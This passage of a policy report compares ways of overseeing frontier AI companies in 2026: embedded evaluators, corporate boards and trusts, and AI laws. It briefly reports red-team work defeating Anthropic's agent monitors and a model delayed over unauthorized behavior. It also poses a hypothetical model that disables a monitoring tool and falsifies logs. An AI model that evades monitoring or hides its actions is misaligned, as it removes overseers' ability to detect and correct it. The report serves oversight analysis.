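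METR's published work is evidence against the suspicion that it simply protects Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and said the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Six months later, it suggested that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold. These objections challenged the main argument of each report, while a captured evaluator could still criticize a company on minor points.

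Gyges makes a stronger case about size and authority. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, which could pay for many more people, though hiring and training them will take time. More money would not give METR any authority. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and no law requires the company to restore it.

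### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long kept examiners at the largest Wall Street banks, and its experience is the best-known test of how well embedded supervisors stay independent of the institutions they oversee.

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim and his colleagues interviewed about two dozen people at the Fed. Their 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, avoided conflict and feared contradicting their bosses. One person said they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Beim recommended hiring people willing to speak up. The report stayed confidential until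 the official commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper companywide policy on conflicts of interest. She later said her superiors pressed her to soften this finding and that the Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied her account and said it dismissed her for her performance.

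Segarra sued, and in 2014 a judge dismissed the case without deciding whose account was true. The judge held that the federal law protecting bank examiners who report violations didn't cover her complaint, because the Fed guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation. That September, ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published extracts from about 46 hours of meetings she had secretly recorded. The recordings show examiners treating the bank cautiously two years after Beim warned about deference, but they don't prove why she lost her job.

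The bank examiners had legal powers that METR and Apollo lack. If an AI company refuses to show an evaluator its records, the evaluator can only complain. Federal law gives bank examiners a right to the bank's records, so Goldman would have been defying the government if it had refused to show Segarra its policies. Obstructing an examination can be a crime. Regulators can also take testimony under oath, order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, and remove its executives.

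Bank examiners also have rules to enforce, such as how much capital a bank must hold. Cotra notes that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are still too vague to verify cleanly, and that scientists have no settled way to measure that risk. She would therefore rather have evaluators investigate and publish evidence than certify that a company is safe.

AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose findings are normally confidential. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic while it is still working there, whereas the public heard Segarra's side only because she made recordings and went to court. But the New York Fed's record suggests that working inside an institution weakens people even when the law is on their side. OpenAI's protocols at least include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Rotating evaluators between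 companies would also help, since nobody would spend years depending on the goodwill of the same colleagues.

### What the evaluators have changed

The clearest example of a change predates the fall pledges. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of them. None of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report for the model it was using.

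This is constraint, but it was easy to accept and welcome, because companies generally want to know about holes in their security. The evidence supports only moderate confidence that the change was real, because the only accounts come from the evaluator and the company. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and reported new vulnerabilities there in October.

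Other publications have informed people but have had no documented effect on the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR also investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to NPR, the November assessment of Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation. The privacy board's reports had their effect in this way, but nobody has yet shown that METR's work changed a law.

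In early December, EconoTimes reported a larger change. Anthropic would delay its next major pretraining run, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January 2027. The company also created a 14-day wait before staff could use newly trained models for research. Both measures could slow Anthropic down, so they look like much better evidence of real constraint.

Timing alone does not show that METR caused the delay. In September, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported slowing some training after a series of incidents that year. The delay could have resulted from those concerns, METR's findings, or commercial reasons. Drafts of the decision from before and after November 5 would help separate these explanations, as would a record of what METR's staff had asked for.

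Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January, and Apollo's later in 2027 if it runs its full four months. Their reports will show which requests OpenAI refused. A reader can then check whether OpenAI held back, retrained or restricted a model because of what the evaluators found, and what happened the first time an evaluator objected to something the company badly wanted to do.

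## Judge the boards and trusts of AI companies

An embedded evaluator who finds a dangerous model can object and can usually publish something about it, but only the company's directors, and whoever appoints them, have the legal authority to stop its release. Google's and Axon's councils never had such authority. OpenAI's board did, and used it in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, who was back within five days.

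### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. Investors had no vote on the board's members. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. After Altman returned, three of the four directors who had voted against him resigned, according to Courthouse News.

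Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, suggests that the board was short of information. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). In a 2024 podcast, she had also said that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

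The directors therefore depended on executives who were willing to talk. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, had weighed his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He wrote a 52-page memo that drew heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her. But Sutskever conceded in a deposition that he knew some of what he wrote only secondhand and had not checked it with the people involved.

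The board also lacked allies. It made Murati interim chief executive, but within days she and Sutskever had signed the employees' letter demanding that the directors resign. Employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some had other reasons to sign. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

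Finally, the directors never gave the public a proper explanation. Toner testified that they acted on a pattern of behavior rather than a single incident, which is hard to explain in a press release. A fuller account would probably have exposed the executives who supplied the evidence. But without one, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who would not say what he had done.

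#### Did the board act well?

Altman called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and told the court that the board had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). Toner defends the dismissal, arguing that the directors could not oversee a chief executive whose word they didn't trust, and that warning him would have let him undermine them first.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board and reported in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had rushed, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

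These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Two senior executives who worked closely with Altman described the same problem under oath, so the directors probably had good reason to distrust him. But they handled the dismissal badly. If they had first had an outside lawyer investigate, they would have had evidence they could cite without naming Murati.

The dismissal still led Altman to give up his board seat and accept the review, although he regained the seat when it ended. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because nobody was asking this board to stop one. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Murati, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

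### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members at that point were Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board; Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release until they deal with its concerns.

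This authority had rested only on OpenAI's own decision. In October 2025 the company reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court over the plan. They let it proceed in return for several commitments:

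- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors get.

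The third commitment gives Kolter some distance from the business, but his fellow directors have much less. Courthouse News reported that in May 2026 seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the exception. If his committee halted a profitable release, the directors deciding whether to keep him would also be accountable for the lost revenue.

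The commitments could also change. One researcher who studied OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that if the structure hurt the share price in OpenAI's IPO, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI would at least have to persuade two public officials, whereas Google could close its council by itself.

The committee is also supposed to receive the embedded evaluators' unredacted findings. This could fix the old board's worst problem, which was that directors depended on executives for the facts. For the first time, the same people could have both the evaluators' knowledge and the power to stop a release.

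The committee is not publicly known to have delayed any release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. The best candidate for such a delay is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

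OpenAI attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns and did not credit the committee. Managers may have expected the committee to object, which is the kind of constraint that defenders of the FISA court describe. They may also have had their own reasons, since the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Minutes showing when the committee first discussed the model would help settle whether it influenced the delay.

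### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic put its safeguard one level above the board, in a trust that chooses directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees" who are barred from directly holding company stock. The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

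Anthropic's seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, through a company they own together. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else that goes to shareholders, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock can't dilute this vote, and the founders would keep it even if they gave away nearly all their own shares. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of founders in their jointly owned company has stayed below three for 90 days.

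The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. In October 2026 the trust had four members and a vacancy. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization. The other members were Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The members' backgrounds support his view, although trustees whose main job is picking directors may need judgment and independence more than technical skill.

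#### What the trust could stop

Press accounts disagree about the trust's power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise and change who sits on the board.

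Suppose the trustees believe that a model due for release in two weeks is dangerous, and the founders disagree. The trustees can't forbid the release, so they would need at least four of the seven directors to vote against it. The trust elects four directors and the founders' share decides the other three, so the trust seems able to block the release.

However, if the trust wants to fill the "designated" seat, one of its four, or to remove the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. The trustees can therefore be sure of replacing only three directors, one short of a majority. In a fight with the founders, the employees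 could decide the outcome, as they did at OpenAI. The designated director might still agree with the trustees, since directors don't have to vote the way their electors want.

Vacancies also matter because they can remove a trust's majority on the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that directors chosen by the trust first became a majority in April 2026. By October one of their seats was empty, which left three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that under the charter in force early that month, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

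People other than the trustees can also change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an arrangement in which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Under the 2026 filing, the trust has no expiration date but can still be amended. Mowshowitz reads the new terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them.

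Four trustees who answer to nobody could make a serious mistake, so a company needs some way to correct it. But the people with that power include the executives whom the trust is supposed to check.

### Rating the two bodies

These ratings follow the same rules as the earlier comparison of nine overseers.

| Feature | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Partial: briefings, the chair's right to attend board meetings, and evaluators' reports | Partial: contact with leadership and notice of some major decisions | Documents |
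| Capacity | Partial: one AI specialist in a small group of part-time directors | Partial: four part-time trustees and no known technical staff | Published membership |
| Opposing advocate | Absent | Absent | Documents |
| Publication | Absent: confidential proceedings | Absent: no published findings | Observed use |
| Stop power | Strong: can halt a release | Partial: can replace most directors | Documents |
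| Tenure protection | Partial: two attorneys general hold commitments, but Altman and other company directors sit on the parent board | Partial: trustees choose their successors, but others can amend the trust | Documents |
| Observed constraint | Absent | Absent | Observed use |

Both bodies work mostly in private, so either may have had an effect that nobody has documented. The trust has appointed directors, but there is no public case of it removing one or of a board majority overruling the founders on safety. The trust could have been involved in Anthropic's decision to postpone its next large training run, but no published source connects it to that decision.

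The ratings based on documents deserve the most suspicion. In October 2023, OpenAI's board would have rated strong on both stop power and tenure, because no investor or executive could legally remove its majority. Most of that majority resigned within weeks.

### Authority and commercial pressure

There is a good case for preferring insiders with authority to outsiders without it. METR can publish a critical review of Anthropic but cannot require the company to respond. OpenAI's committee can halt a release the same day, without convincing the public or disclosing any secrets. The records of the FISA court and the Dutch surveillance board also support this view.

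The counterargument is that authority means little if using it would wreck the company. OpenAI's directors found that employees and an investor could defeat them without a vote. Much more money is now at stake. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic also has to ask its new shareholders for patience while it spends billions, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

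Anthropic's structure partly addresses this objection. Shareholders can't outvote the founders, and the company's status as a public benefit corporation helps protect directors from lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit. But the founders also own large stakes, and neither protection stops employees from leaving or customers from switching to a competitor, which are the pressures that would build fastest during a long delay.

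Commercial pressure makes outside evaluators more valuable to a board, even though they have no authority of their own. The 2023 directors had to ask employees to trust them. A committee that halted a release could instead cite independent findings, provided the evaluators' contract let them publish enough for the staff to judge.

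## Judge AI laws and government accords

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but only under commitments the company negotiated. METR works inside Anthropic for as long as Anthropic lets it. A law could give an overseer powers that a company can't take back. Many laws and government accords instead let the company choose its auditor, write its own safety rules and decide when a model is ready.

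| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors the company hires | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verification organizations | The federal regulator, by withholding approval |
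| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked proposal | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal court |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The company | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The company | The company |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | The company, and the European Commission if it chooses | The European Commission, within the EU |

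### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the layers as company controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

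Under deadlines the White House added in early December, the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. This sequence is awkward because the auditors will negotiate their contracts before they know what standard they are auditing against.

Each company hires its own auditor, so unless the January standards change this, the company will also pay the auditor and can replace it. The company doesn't have to act on a bad finding, because Trump called the accord "morally binding" and courts don't enforce moral obligations. The company's managers and directors would decide what to do, and the auditor's contract would determine whether anyone else heard about the finding. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so a company that ignored its auditor might help bring about stricter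 rules. Dario Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

The accord could still constrain its signatories somewhat. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to bring in outside evaluators, so if they do so by December 31, that would be only weak evidence that the accord changed their behavior. It would be stronger evidence if the other four signatories did the same.

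Two weeks before the signing, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders. They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but pointed out that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked Congress for binding standards set by the government and for mandatory independent audits.

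### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a model needs permission before release.

#### The FRONTIER Act

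Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act of July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill, describes tiers of duties that grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish reports on it and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which would cover roughly five companies, the developer must keep an independent verification organization for continuing assessment.

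The government would license these organizations, but the developer would hire one, so the company would seemingly still pick its own examiner from an approved list. According to PRIA, a policy-tracking site, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules for them. Developers could redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Large developers would have to tell the government about catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. State attorneys general could also request the reports.

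PRIA reports that under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that defying an emergency order could bring a $10 million penalty and up to ten years in prison. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Licensed verification organizations would therefore have no government definition of a safe model.

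#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the usual burden by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. If officials were slow, understaffed or unsure, the model would wait, whereas under an emergency power it would be released. The FISA court has the same advantage over agencies that need its permission.

Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent verification organizations for testing. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already handles releases. Formalizing the process would be an improvement if the bill gave companies written criteria and left a record of each decision, since outsiders can't assess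 approvals that officials give informally by telephone.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three bills. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

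The draft goes further than the others in regulating research that AI does itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

By the standards used for earlier overseers, this is the only one of the three bills with both strong access and strong stop power, and the company would not choose its evaluators. But the evaluators would work for a department whose head the president can dismiss, so their tenure protection would be weak.

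The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not begin for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could stop a dangerous model but might not know about it. The FISA court had the same problem with the phone-records program.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that to block a model, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

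Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine companies periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal court for an order.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Under the draft bill, a court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users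 and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this could make dangerous models legally harder to block. But he says the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

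Anthropic told Politico that the draft followed "sensible" policies the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

A court is a reasonable check on officials who might block a model for political reasons. The trouble is that the government must both meet a high threshold and bear the entire burden of proof. A model caught tampering with its developer's monitoring could be alarming without posing a provable, imminent threat to 50 people. The department would also have to build its own case, using evidence from evaluators the company may have chosen because they were easy to work with.

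### Laws already passed

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects safety staff who take certain concerns to the authorities.

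SB 53 gives outsiders no right to examine a model. The state can fine a company but can't block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue takes in in under two hours.

The law also holds each company largely to a framework the company wrote. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI had promised in its framework. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A company that can write ambiguous promises and then interpret them is in much the same position as the employers Lauren Edelman studied.

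The state's first yearly summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will be the first official evidence of how much companies are reporting. California already seems to consider the law insufficient. On November 18 it published recommendations for state-set baseline standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

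New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to handle the reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule was the closest thing the bill had to a stop power, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it. Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

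#### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, seek access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $150 million.

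The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to use them. The Act also mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model away from European customers while the company's staff in San Francisco went on using it.

### One problem under three schemes

Suppose a company's engineers discover that a model they use internally has been switching off a monitoring tool and altering the logs to hide it. The company plans to release the model in ten days. Its executives think they can fix the problem in time, but some of the safety staff disagree.

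| | White House accord | SB 53 | SAFE AI Act draft, once fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it? | The internal safety team, and the auditor if its contract covers internal use | The state Office of Emergency Services | Government evaluators in the company |
| When? | When the company tells the auditor, or the auditor finds it | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Possibly before staff start using the model |
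| Who may speak? | The auditor, as far as its contract allows | Safety staff may go to the authorities with legal protection | Evaluators may report to the Commerce Department |
| Who can stop the release? | The company | The company | The Commerce Secretary |

SB 53 requires a company to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the behavior shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgment first. If it decides that the incident qualifies but poses no immediate threat to life, it could release the model on the tenth day and report the incident on the fifteenth. It would still have to publish its risk assessment with the model and could not lawfully make misleading claims about the danger. Officials would hear about the incident a week before the release under New York's deadline, but they couldn't stop the release either.

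The SAFE draft is the only one of the three that gives people outside the company the information and the power to act. It might still fail if the evaluators missed the altered logs or the secretary ignored their findings, but an investigator could at least find out later what the evaluators reported and when.

### Objections

Some companies and commentators object to the cost. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded FRONTIER. The objection has some force for a small laboratory, but FRONTIER's heaviest duties apply only to companies that have spent $10 billion on AI in three years. For them, the main burden would probably be delay, especially under MONITOR, where every advanced model has to wait.

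Giving more people access makes leaks more likely, and a government office that held several companies' models would be an attractive target for foreign spies. These risks are a better argument against sending models to Washington than against SAFE's proposal to put evaluators in the companies' own offices. A law could also penalize evaluators who disclose trade secrets and protect those who report a danger to the proper authority.

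Government misuse is a more serious worry. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects its experience of being targeted by "a capricious executive branch". A president could press the Commerce Secretary to block a critic's model or approve an ally's. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process alongside the emergency power, and a court could overturn an unjustified block. But nobody is likely to sue over a favor to an ally, so the law would also need to make the evaluators' advice available to Congress or an inspector general.

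Britain's rule for urgent surveillance lets officials act before judicial review. An AI law could similarly let officials halt a release for a few days while a court considers the evidence. Bureau of AI adds that emergency powers need clear triggers and tested shutdown procedures, or officials may hesitate to use them.

The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to fix by statute. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favors licensed private verifiers over government testing "because the tests don't exist yet". Private groups may well find it easier to hire people and change their methods. But if companies choose their own verifiers, those who ask the fewest questions could get the most work.

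The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators independently. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, the same scarce experts could work under several laws without depending on the companies they examine. Congress could add such a body to FRONTIER or MONITOR without first building a large government testing staff.
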